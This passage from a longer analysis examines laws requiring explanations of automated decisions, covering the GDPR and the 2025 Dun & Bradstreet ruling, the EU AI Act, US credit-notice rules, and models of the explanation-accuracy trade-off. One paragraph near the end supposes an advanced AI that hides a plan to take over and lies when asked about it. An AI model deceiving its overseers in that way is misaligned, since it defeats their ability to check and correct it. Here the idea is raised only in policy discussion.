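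Both studies told people to assume that more explanation meant less accuracy. This assumption is the second step of the black box argument, and it is false or nearly so for many kinds of tabular data. A juror who wanted the most accurate kidney match had no option that also came with an explanation. When Nussberger and colleagues asked about explanation without trading it against accuracy, people rated it well above "moderately important", even for an AI that was right 90 percent of the time.

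## How has the law answered the claim that explanation is impossible or too costly?

In Europe and the United States, a company that turns someone down for credit often has to tell them why, and it can't use the complexity of its software as an excuse. These laws mostly require a short, true account of one decision, written for the person it affects, which is far less than the complete explanations that Yampolskiy considers impossible.

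### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European Union's main rules on automated decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

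For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only in its nonbinding preamble, and in 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025.

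A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating business, assessed her automatically and found that she wasn't creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. By then it had told CK little more than that certain socio-demographic facts about her had been "given equal weighting". The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing new since, and CK sued again.

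The information she did receive showed that she had very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had concluded that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was untrue.

That court appointed an expert, who said CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

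The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. A lender that handed over a hundred facts and a hundred weights, as in Yampolskiy's mortgage example, would fail to comply. Saying nothing would also fail, because the Court ruled that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain.

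The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is the kind of explanation that Martens and colleagues illustrated with 200 dollars of extra income. A company can produce one without understanding its model. If $f(x)$ is the customer's score and $t$ is the pass mark, the company looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to her data for which

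$$f(x + \delta) \ge t.$$

Suppose a customer scores 580 and needs 600 (these figures are invented). The company has 20 facts about her and tries ten other values for each, which takes 200 runs of the model. It finds that she would have scored 605 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If no single change is enough, it can try every pair of facts, which takes 19,000 runs. For a typical credit model this probably takes seconds, so the cost of computing is a weak reason not to explain the decision.

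However, several changes may each reverse the same decision, and the company could leave out an embarrassing one, as in Martens and colleagues' example of the rejected woman. The Court reduced this risk by requiring that people be able to understand which of their data the company used, but it did not say which changes a company must disclose.

The case is also a less direct test of the black box argument than it looks. Dun & Bradstreet relied on secrecy in its defence, and nothing in the judgment suggests that its scoring method was a network that nobody could understand. The Court clearly stated that complexity is no excuse, but it has yet to apply this to a company that cannot explain why its model rejected someone.

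The Court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This procedure also helps with Norvig's worry that explanations may be made up afterward, because someone independent can compare the explanation with the model. But it is slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the national court still had to decide CK's dispute, as the Court explained in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

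### A second European right with an uncertain start

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 may not apply.

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions. Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), people can demand an explanation when an organization uses a "high-risk" AI system to help make a decision that seriously affects them and that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications and analyzing CVs (Euronews, *European Commission delays full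 implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR.

Article 86 makes no exception for complex systems, although other EU or national laws can create exceptions. It may not require much, however, because its wording leaves open whether the "main elements" of a decision include the reasons for the model's output. A bank might satisfy it by saying that its AI rated a loan applicant as risky, that a loan officer gave this rating the most weight, and that the officer was also concerned about her short time in her job. The applicant would know what role the AI had played but not why it had rated her as risky.

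The right was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The delay became law in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* give December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterward.

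The effect on Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter of the AI Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems, it is not among the eight changes Orrick lists, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives the original date. So the right may already formally apply, but it depends on a category of systems whose other rules are on hold. A court may have to decide which date applies.

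According to Orrick, one of the main reasons for the delay was that companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. The delay does not mean that European lawmakers have accepted that AI cannot be explained.

### Why American lenders must give reasons

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, to require American lenders to explain why they refuse credit. Lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination, help applicants learn how to improve their credit, and let them correct mistakes. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

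Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons in the notice. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards. The reasons have to be the factors that the lender actually scored, even if their connection to credit seems unclear. If the age of the applicant's car counted against her, the lender must say so. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so the duty is much easier to meet than a duty to explain the model would be.

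The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a method for choosing the reasons. The lender takes the applicant's points for each factor, $f_j(x_j)$, and subtracts them from the average points, $\bar f_j$, of people who only just passed:

$$g_j = \bar f_j - f_j(x_j).$$

The largest gaps are the principal reasons. The figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap |
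|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Income | 45 | 43 | −2 |
| Total | 135 | 175 | 40 |

The notice would list her payment record first and her debts second. A clerk could work out this order for a scorecard or any other generalized additive model, because each factor has its own points.

With a more complex model, the lost points may not belong to any one factor. Suppose a model takes off 40 points only from people who have high debts *and* have recently changed jobs. SHAP, a method that averages a feature's effect over combinations of the others, would typically attribute 20 points to each factor, and the lender could then list both in its notice. The notice would be accurate but incomplete, and the applicant might think she had to fix both problems when fixing either would restore all 40 points.

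In a circular printed in the Federal Register (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency chiefly responsible for these rules, said that lenders may not use a model for credit decisions if it is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for those decisions. It is no defense that the technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The bureau allowed for post-hoc explanations but warned that they only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible with a model that is hard to interpret.

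The bureau accepted that it might be impossible to explain how some models reach their decisions, as the black box argument claims, but concluded that lenders should use different models in those cases.

### What is left of the 2022 position

The bureau no longer officially holds this position. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, it withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one on how lenders should use the sample forms for these notices. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn at once. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes Russell Vought, the head of the bureau, as writing that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". In the meantime, the bureau was not to enforce or rely on the documents.

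The withdrawal had limited effect because the circular was, by its own terms, a statement of policy that created no legal duties. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for complicated technology. A lender could now argue in court for such an exception without an official circular against it, but would still have to explain how a notice can be accurate if the lender doesn't know the reasons. Other federal agencies and state attorneys general can also enforce the law, and rejected applicants have sued under it.

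In April 2026 the bureau made large changes to Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three main changes, none of which concerns the duty to give reasons. One effectively ended liability under the Act for "disparate impact", which occurs when a policy unintentionally harms one group more than another. Examiners look for disparate impact by comparing outcomes across groups, much as Norvig recommended for black boxes. Federal credit law therefore now gives lenders less reason to test their outputs for bias but still requires them to explain refusals, which is almost the reverse of what the Commons committee advised.

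In July 2026 Andrew Liput, who runs a risk-management company, wrote in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau had restated its old position that May in a "Circular 2026-03". This is unconfirmed. His description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two.

Some states are adding their own rules. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If AI leads them to deny a loan or a new account, they must show the customer all the data it used and provide a way to correct errors. A bank can do that without understanding its model. These rules will help a customer whose income is wrong in the bank's files, but not one who was rejected on correct data and wants to know which facts counted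 against her.

### What lenders did

Fifty years of American lending provide one of the best tests of the claim that a duty to explain stops innovation. Lenders kept using computers, and by 1997 a Federal Reserve governor was describing the use of AI to assess consumer loans, as her successor Michael Barr recalled (Barr 2025). When it issued its circular, the CFPB said that law-abiding lenders had long used advanced methods and been able to give their reasons, according to Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022).

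Some of the innovation went into complying with the law. In 2018 Equifax, a large American credit bureau, introduced a neural network for credit scoring designed to produce the reasons lenders need. In an ordinary network, an extra missed payment might lower one person's score and raise another's, which would make the reasons given to applicants confusing. Equifax restricted its network so that each factor could push the score in only one direction. One simple way to guarantee this is to allow no negative weights and to use only functions that never fall as their input rises. A higher input then never lowers the output of any unit or of the network as a whole. Developers first reverse the sign of any factor that should lower the score, such as missed payments.

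As with the expert rules in the DNA experiment, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the restriction is true. The network loses nothing useful if missed payments never make a borrower safer, but it will be less accurate if they sometimes do.

These examples show that lenders could innovate under a duty to explain, but they don't show that the duty never held innovation back. Nobody knows what American lenders would have built without it, and banks leave no public record of the models they abandoned because their lawyers objected. The bureau also had an interest in saying that compliance was easy.

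Credit is also a favorable case for explanation. Lenders mostly use tabular data, where readable models lose the least accuracy. A lender would find it much harder to comply if it used a language model to read an applicant's bank statements and emails, because it would have to list the factors "actually considered" and the model may not have factors that anyone can list. Lenders' success with scorecards is therefore little evidence that a similar duty would be easy to meet for the most capable models.

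### The Lords would have waited

The strictest proposal came from a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of Britain's Parliament. In *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published in April 2018, the committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee acknowledged that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until researchers found a solution.

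The government disagreed in its response that June. It accepted that transparency matters, but thought that overemphasizing it could deter developers and that some systems, such as deep learning, were prohibitively difficult to make transparent. It wanted to weigh these problems against the benefits of AI. Its position was close to the second and third steps of the black box argument, and came six years before the Commons committee advised accepting unexplainable models.

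The government's objection is strong if the Lords used "full" to mean a complete account of how a network reaches its answers, because their rule would then have blocked almost every use of deep learning in medicine, including a stroke-diagnosis system like the one that most of the citizen jurors preferred a year later. It is weak if they would have been satisfied with the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice accepted in 2025, because many lenders and employers could have complied straight away.

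Parliament never enacted the Lords' rule. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed its version of Article 22. Organizations can now automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. British courts may take account of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, but it doesn't bind them.

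### Benefits that nobody sees

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington, has been one of the most persistent critics of these duties. In 2017, before the GDPR took effect, its analyst Nick Wallace called the right to an explanation a harmful restriction on AI. He argued that the most advanced algorithms are hard or impossible to explain, so companies would have to use simpler ones or pay people to make the decisions. He also thought it was unfair to require explanations for algorithms' decisions when people often don't have to explain similar ones.

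The critics' best point is that these losses are invisible. A rejected borrower can complain about a bad explanation. But if the law kept the bank from building a more accurate model that would have approved her, she will get a clear letter about her payment record and never know what she lost. Politicians therefore hear more often from people black boxes have harmed than from people they would have helped.

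American credit law requires a bank to give reasons whether a person or a program refuses the loan, so the complaint about a double standard doesn't apply to it. A company can give the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested by rerunning the model it has, so it doesn't need a simpler one. Wallace's argument is much stronger against a rule like the Lords', or against the CFPB's 2022 position when a lender can't identify the reasons.

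Critics can cite good evidence that the GDPR as a whole was costly. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half.

However, neither study measured the effect of the duty to explain. The GDPR also required companies to get valid consent, limit the data they collect and report leaks, and it set large fines for violations. A flashlight app has to follow the rules on collecting data, but it makes no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, that would need explaining. The duty to explain automated decisions is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the apps to disappear, though it may have discouraged investors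 in lending or recruitment software.

The 2025 judgment could allow a better test, in which researchers compare how quickly EU and British lenders adopt complex models. EU lenders now know they must explain automated refusals, while British lenders work under similar wording but are not bound by that interpretation. Researchers would have to account for Britain's own changes in 2025 and other differences between the two markets.

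### Reasons that may not do their job

Other critics doubt that these explanations achieve what lawmakers want from them. Babic and Cohen argue that the law should require explanations only if they help people decide what to do, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgments about who is to blame. They think post-hoc explanations often fail on all three, because a second program produces them to match a decision the first program has already made.

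This is a fair objection to laws that would accept any plausible account from a tool like LIME. It applies less well to the explanation the Court of Justice suggested. A customer who is told "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for three years" learns something true, and she may be able to act on it by waiting. But she still doesn't know why her time at that address affects the model's decision, so she can't judge whether the company treated her fairly.

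In *Lost in Translation*, Hofit Wasserman-Rozen, Ran Gilad-Bachrach and Niva Elkin-Koren compare AI explanation tools with the reasons that judges and officials give. Written reasons make an appeal possible, as Maclure stressed, and having to write them may lead a judge to notice a weakness in her argument and change her mind. They also treat the losing side as people who deserve an answer, and they strengthen the public's acceptance of the courts. *Lost in Translation* concludes that AI explanation tools serve only this last purpose well. The tools come too late to improve the decision and give the person affected little help, but they make the system look more legitimate, which is dangerous if the system doesn't deserve it.

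Having to explain decisions may change what a lender does, even though it won't change how a neural network makes its next decision. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to give reasons, and Equifax designed its network around the notices its customers would have to send. In both cases the duty affects people before the model makes any decision. But it can do so only if the law requires accurate reasons, because otherwise a lender can build any model it likes and add a plausible list of reasons afterward.

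CK's case supports both sides. The account she received did not improve the decision, and it could have given a false impression that the company had been open with her. But it clearly contradicted the refusal, which gave the Vienna court a reason to doubt the account. If the company had sent a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would probably have had no reason to suspect anything, and no court would have asked to see the formula.

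## How should explanation be weighed against performance?

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for their models. A lender can look for the most accurate model whose decisions it can explain. Engineers handle many requirements this way. A bridge designer, for example, looks for the cheapest design that can carry a stated load. The load requirement may double the cost, or add nothing if the cheapest design was already strong enough.

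Requiring explanation constrains the choice of model, and how much this reduces performance depends on the task, the kind of explanation and how much of it people demand. This is the main reply to the second step of the black box argument.

### What a little more explanation costs

Let $P(m)$ be the performance of a model $m$, and let $E(m)$ be the level of explanation it offers to a particular person for a particular purpose. An organization that insists on at least level $e$ can achieve

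$$V(e) = \max_m \,\{\,P(m) : E(m) \ge e\,\}.$$

If it raises the requirement by a small amount $\Delta$, the price of the extra explanation is

$$V(e) - V(e+\Delta).$$

A stricter explanation requirement can't improve the performance of the best model allowed, because it only narrows the choice of models. No performance is lost if the best model already meets the stricter requirement.

In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) set up the problem in almost the same way. They look for the model with the lowest error, subject to a limit on how hard it is to interpret. They measure that difficulty by the number of steps a person needs to build the model from nothing, such as adding a coefficient to a formula or a question to a decision tree.

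Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight. A model that uses neither measurement has a mean squared error of 2.04, and a model that uses both has an error of 0.25. Their figures imply that the best model using height alone would have an error of about 0.42. Dropping weight therefore adds about 0.17 to the error, and dropping height as well adds about 1.62 more, almost ten times as much. In this example, the accuracy lost by simplifying the model depends heavily on how far it is simplified.

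Counting steps can also miss what makes a model hard to follow. The formula with both measurements is 2.12 times height *minus* 0.94 times weight, although heavier children are generally older. If a person starts with the height term, the error falls to 1.13 and then to 0.25. If they start with the weight term, it first rises to 4.74, which is worse than having no model. Bertsimas and colleagues think a good measure of interpretability should account for the accuracy of these intermediate steps. But different measures can give different accuracy losses for the same data, so a claim that explanation lowers accuracy by two points means little without the definition of interpretability and the set of models used.

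An analyst can also work in the opposite direction, by fixing the price and letting a program find the level of explanation. Rudin does this for short lists of rules. Her program minimizes

$$\text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point. This approach suits an analyst who knows how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter list. A lender with a legal duty to give reasons needs the constraint instead, because it must give them even when doing so makes the model less accurate.

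Making models easier to explain sometimes reduces accuracy very little on real data. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people how well they understood each column in two datasets, one on phone customers who might leave and one on whether a person smokes. They trained some models on the five most predictive columns and others on the five that people understood best among the ten most predictive. With the better-understood columns, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in three comparisons and rose by 0.2 in the fourth. Restricting the choice of columns can't raise the best achievable accuracy, so the rise must be due to chance or to a search that had missed better columns. The study used ratings from only 54 people, who were not necessarily the intended users, and it didn't test whether anyone found the new explanations more helpful.

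### More time can improve both

The curve $V(e)$ depends on which models an organization can build. Better data or a better algorithm can raise the whole curve, as New York's engineers found when they corrected the manhole records. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) therefore adds development time as a third dimension. A team with a fixed deadline may have to give up some performance for explanation, but more time, money or expertise may allow it to improve both.

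They use this point to criticize Rudin. Even if an accurate readable model exists, a team may not find it in time, because even finding the best decision tree is a very hard computational problem. They also think her comparison is unfair, because her readable models get months of expert work on the data, but she doesn't ask how well people could explain a black box after spending as many months reverse-engineering it. That is a reasonable thing to ask, although people might still not be able to explain a large language model very well.

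Waiting for a better model also causes losses. Crook and colleagues suggest adding up losses over time, including those from the current system while the team works. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's current procedure misses 100 cases a month. A black box would be ready in two months and miss 60 a month. A readable model would take a year and miss 55 a month. Over two years, the hospital would miss 1,860 cases if it waited for the readable model and 1,520 if it adopted the black box and kept it. If it used the black box for ten months and then switched, it would miss 1,460. People who argue about which model to choose can easily overlook this option.

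Crook and colleagues don't measure any of these quantities, and their graph of the three-way trade-off is as idealized as DARPA's chart. But they make the disagreement more precise, because explanation may reduce performance this month without reducing it next year.

### Counting the errors that remain after appeals

So far, $P(m)$ has measured a model working alone. But people can contest a model's decisions, and they can do so more effectively if they know the reasons for them. A less accurate model that explains its decisions can therefore leave fewer errors uncorrected.

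Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year and can choose between two models. All the figures are invented.

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 500 | 600 |
| Share that appeals correct | 5% | 30% |
| Errors that remain | 475 | 420 |

The readable model makes 100 more errors but leaves 55 fewer. If $a$ is the share of its errors that appeals correct, it does better when

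$$600(1-a) < 475,$$

which means that $a$ has to be above about 21 percent. If each explanation costs £2 and everyone gets one, the office spends £20,000 to avoid 55 errors, or about £364 per error. That is cheap if an error deprives a family of £3,000 that it was entitled to, but expensive if the office is handing out £50 vouchers.

The result depends on who appeals. People complain when an office wrongly refuses them, but hardly anyone complains about receiving money by mistake. Suppose half of each model's errors are wrongful approvals that nobody appeals, so the correction rates apply only to the wrongful refusals. The readable model then leaves 510 errors uncorrected and the opaque one 487.5. The readable model would match the opaque one only if 37.5 percent of its wrongful refusals were corrected.

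Appeals also take staff time and introduce new mistakes. If reviewers in the original example reversed 55 correct decisions, the readable model's advantage would disappear. On the other hand, the office might need to explain only its refusals. Explaining 3,000 refusals would cost £6,000, or £109 for each error avoided.

The office could also keep the opaque model and give people better post-hoc explanations. If these explanations helped appeals correct more than 16 percent of the model's errors, fewer than 420 would remain. A readable model has an advantage only if its explanations do more to help people find mistakes. Accuracy scores don't measure this, so the office would have to try both systems and count the successful appeals.

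### Which rule should decide?

Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggested treating the sale of a black box in such a case as a form of false advertising. Companies would have to make sure that no equally accurate interpretable model existed, and researchers could challenge them by building one.

This rule is modest and seems unlikely to harm customers. But it would let the benefits office use the opaque model, which makes fewer errors before appeals, even though the readable one leaves fewer people with a wrong decision after appeals. The office could avoid this by measuring performance by the errors that remain after appeals. Regulators would also need to decide how close two models' performance must be for them to work "equally well." Rudin herself warned that applying the rule too broadly could discourage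 companies from doing useful work. She suggested paying developers a lump sum for readable models that the public could then use freely.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) goes further and would sometimes require an explanation even when providing one has drawbacks. It was written for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, who concluded that people should demand explanations when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A company might not make a smart toaster at all if it had to explain why the bread is ready. But society may accept a slightly less accurate loan model if people can check that it doesn't discriminate.

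Doshi-Velez and Kortz observed that people already weigh explanation against performance when dealing with one another. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors usually don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. People generally demand an explanation when the decision affects somebody else, knowing that it was wrong would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect an error. They recommended applying roughly the same standard to AI for now, so that nobody could escape a duty to explain by handing the decision to a machine.

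The third condition is harder to apply to software. A doctor can often give reasons months later, when a patient complains. Nobody can reconstruct a program's decision unless the developers arranged to store the inputs and the version of the model, and they have to pay for this before anyone suspects a mistake. Doshi-Velez and Kortz acknowledged this problem, and also that there was little data on what explanations cost. In the benefits office, their rule favors the readable model if avoiding an error is worth more than £364, but the office and the claimants may estimate that value very differently.

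Weinberger, who belonged to the same working group, preferred to regulate the goals a system optimizes. For self-driving cars, the public would decide how to rank aims such as fewer deaths, shorter journeys and less pollution, and regulators would check whether the cars achieved them. Manufacturers could use any model that met the targets. One advantage is that people would have to argue openly about what they want. This approach can also lead to explanations indirectly. If the government allowed the benefits office no more than 450 errors after appeals, only the readable model would qualify. The approach works less well when people can't agree on a measurable goal, or when the measure leaves something out. Meeting an annual target also does little to help a claimant who has been wrongly refused.

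A strict ban on unexplained decisions avoids these calculations. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) argues that if nobody can explain an AI system's decisions, people should not use it for high-stakes ones. The Lords committee and the CFPB's withdrawn circular took a similar position. The Cardiff essay supports a right to explanation because opaque procedures can hide unfair criteria and because people need to know the criteria to plan their lives. A teenager who knows that a university counts math grades and community service can work on both, even if the university has never treated anyone unfairly.

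The argument about planning is easy to miss because it applies before anyone has made a decision. It also requires a different kind of explanation, since the teenager needs to know the general criteria and not just the reasons for one rejection. But the ban sets no limit on how much performance people may have to give up. It would still require the best explainable system even if that system made 2,000 errors in 10,000 decisions and an unexplainable one made 500.

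People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control may also see slowing it down as a benefit of explainability laws. A duty to explain would probably be harder to meet for systems whose internal concepts are alien to people, so it might steer companies away from the systems that would be hardest to control. A supporter of the black box argument would count a six-month delay as a loss, but on this view it could be one of the law's main advantages.

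This argument depends on whether the law would slow dangerous systems more than safe ones. A law about loan refusals probably wouldn't, because credit models are not the systems people fear. A law covering every output of a general-purpose model might amount to a ban on progress, and a narrower one might be full of loopholes. It is also unclear what would count as a useful explanation. Rewording the question "Do you plan to take over the world?" wouldn't reveal much, since a model with such a plan would have reason to deny it however people asked. Researchers would have to find the model's internal estimate of its chances of success, change it, and see whether the answer changed. That would be a far harder version of the experiment in which researchers replaced Texas with California. Developers might also claim to have found the right estimate when they hadn't.

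### An audit that looks for the disagreement

A regulator can allow complex models and still check them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares two policies for a regulator that can't follow a lender's full model. The lender wants accurate predictions of who will repay. The regulator also wants a smaller gap between the scores of minority and other applicants. It could allow only models simple enough to follow completely. Or it could allow a complex model, check a short summary of how a few variables relate to the scores, and require that summary to match a target.

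Call the lender's preferred predictions $f_L$, the regulator's preferred predictions $f_R$, and the variables in the summary $x$. If both policies use the same variables, the regulator does better with the audit when

$$\min_\beta \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_L - f_R - x^\top\beta)^2\bigr] \;<\; \min_\beta \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_R - x^\top\beta)^2\bigr].$$

Choosing between a summary of the lender's model and a simpler model means comparing what each would miss. The summary misses part of the disagreement between the lender and the regulator, and the lender can still do as it likes there. A simple model would miss some of the predictions the regulator wants. If the lender and regulator disagree about only a few things, the regulator can check those and leave the rest of the model alone. If they disagree widely, or about something a short summary can't capture, a simple model may be safer.

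This also affects which explanation the regulator should ask for. Suppose an employer uses a model to score applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their work history. Degrees may account for most of the variation in the scores, so a general-purpose explanation would feature them. But if women have more gaps, an employer worried about discrimination learns more from an explanation of how the model treats gaps. Blattner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best summary uses the variables that best predict the disagreement. Most explanation tools instead select the variables that best describe the model as a whole.

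They tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit files from people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosted trees and 518 variables, while the simple model and the summaries used five variables each. A lender would approve anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent. The gap in the table is how much more often the lender would approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants.

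| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | about 0 | 0.103 |

With the targeted audit, the complex model had both a smaller gap and a smaller error than the simple model. Its error was about 10 percent higher than with no audit, but explanation doesn't account for all of that increase. Much of it may come from reducing the gap, and the regulator would have to accept that part even if it understood the model perfectly.

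The result is good evidence against demanding a fully transparent model in every case, but a linear formula with five variables is a weak baseline. A GAM with thirty variables might have come much closer. Blattner and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows as much about borrowers as the lender does and can say exactly what it wants. In a second test, the regulator cared about how well the model would predict in a recession. The targeted audit reduced the recession error to 0.156, compared with 0.196 for the lender's simple model. In good times, however, the audited model had a higher error than the simple one (0.125 versus 0.104), so the lender might well object.

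The audit's explanation also goes to the regulator, and a borrower who is refused a loan learns nothing from it about her own case. The lender could still rerun the model to find what change would have reversed the decision.

### Could a free explanation do harm?

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) finds that a law requiring full explanation can leave everyone worse off, even assuming that explanations cost nothing to produce and don't reduce accuracy.

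Their model has two competing firms, which could be lenders. Leaving out a constant, a customer's benefit from a firm is

$$\theta q - p - t(1-\xi)d,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the product, $\theta$ is how much this customer cares about quality, and $p$ is the price. The last term is the loss from an explanation that doesn't suit the customer. It depends on the distance $d$ between the kind of explanation she wants and the kind the firm offers, on how much a poor fit matters ($t$), and on the level of explanation $\xi$, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for full.

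Suppose one lender lists the factors that counted against an applicant, and another tells her what she could change. Some customers prefer the list and others the advice, so each lender can charge a little more without losing all its customers. When $\xi$ reaches 1, the last term disappears, because a full explanation satisfies everyone whichever form it takes. The lenders then have one less way to differ, so they compete harder on price.

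Full explanation can harm customers, even though lower prices would normally benefit them, because under some conditions it pushes both firms' profits below zero. Both then leave the market, and nobody gets a loan. If the firms offer the same kind of explanation, too strict a requirement can instead leave no stable combination of prices and quality. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as a policy failure, but a model without a stable outcome doesn't predict that real customers would suffer.

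The paper's results are more favorable to regulation than its title suggests. When the government chooses the required level well, a mandate generally does at least as well as letting each firm decide whether to offer explanations at that level. The mandate adds nothing when customers care little about explanations or when quality is cheap to provide. In one version of the unregulated market, both firms choose the level $1 - 1/(36\beta t)$, where $\beta$ reflects the cost of quality. If $\beta t$ is 1, this is about 97 percent of a full explanation, even though providing the rest would cost the firms nothing.

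Mohammadi and colleagues don't test their model on data, and they leave out most of the reasons for requiring explanations. In the model, an explanation never exposes discrimination, helps an appeal or helps a developer find a fault. They also assume that every customer buys from one of the two firms. But a person refused by both lenders can't choose the one that explains its decisions better, and a defendant can't choose another court because its software is clearer.

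### When explanation is not for sale

All these calculations require a trustworthy measure of performance. The pneumonia researchers didn't have one, and they discovered this only because a readable set of rules exposed the asthma pattern. So they couldn't have decided beforehand how much performance to give up for an explanation.

Better performance also can't justify withholding explanations if people have a right to them. Suppose the benefits office found an opaque model that left only 300 errors after appeals, 120 fewer than the readable one, and gave this as a reason to stop explaining its refusals. A claimant could answer that the office still owes her its reasons for refusing her claim, even if it gets more of other people's claims right. She might also say that a £10 payment wouldn't remove that obligation.

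The constraint formulation can accommodate a right like this. Lawmakers set a minimum $e$ that no gain in performance can lower, and the office then chooses the best model above it, but lawmakers no longer derive the minimum by comparing costs and benefits. This becomes difficult when no adequate system reaches the minimum, or when the right conflicts with another one. The Cardiff essay accepts that people have to weigh explanation against other rights and goods, such as a company's trade secrets and the danger that applicants will game the criteria.

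The law requires reasons for some decisions but not others. Doshi-Velez and Kortz note that American judges must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge it, but a jury cannot be required to explain why it believed a witness. One justification for exempting juries is that having to give reasons in public might push jurors toward popular verdicts that are legally wrong. So even courts, where reasons matter a great deal, sometimes give up explanation to get better decisions.

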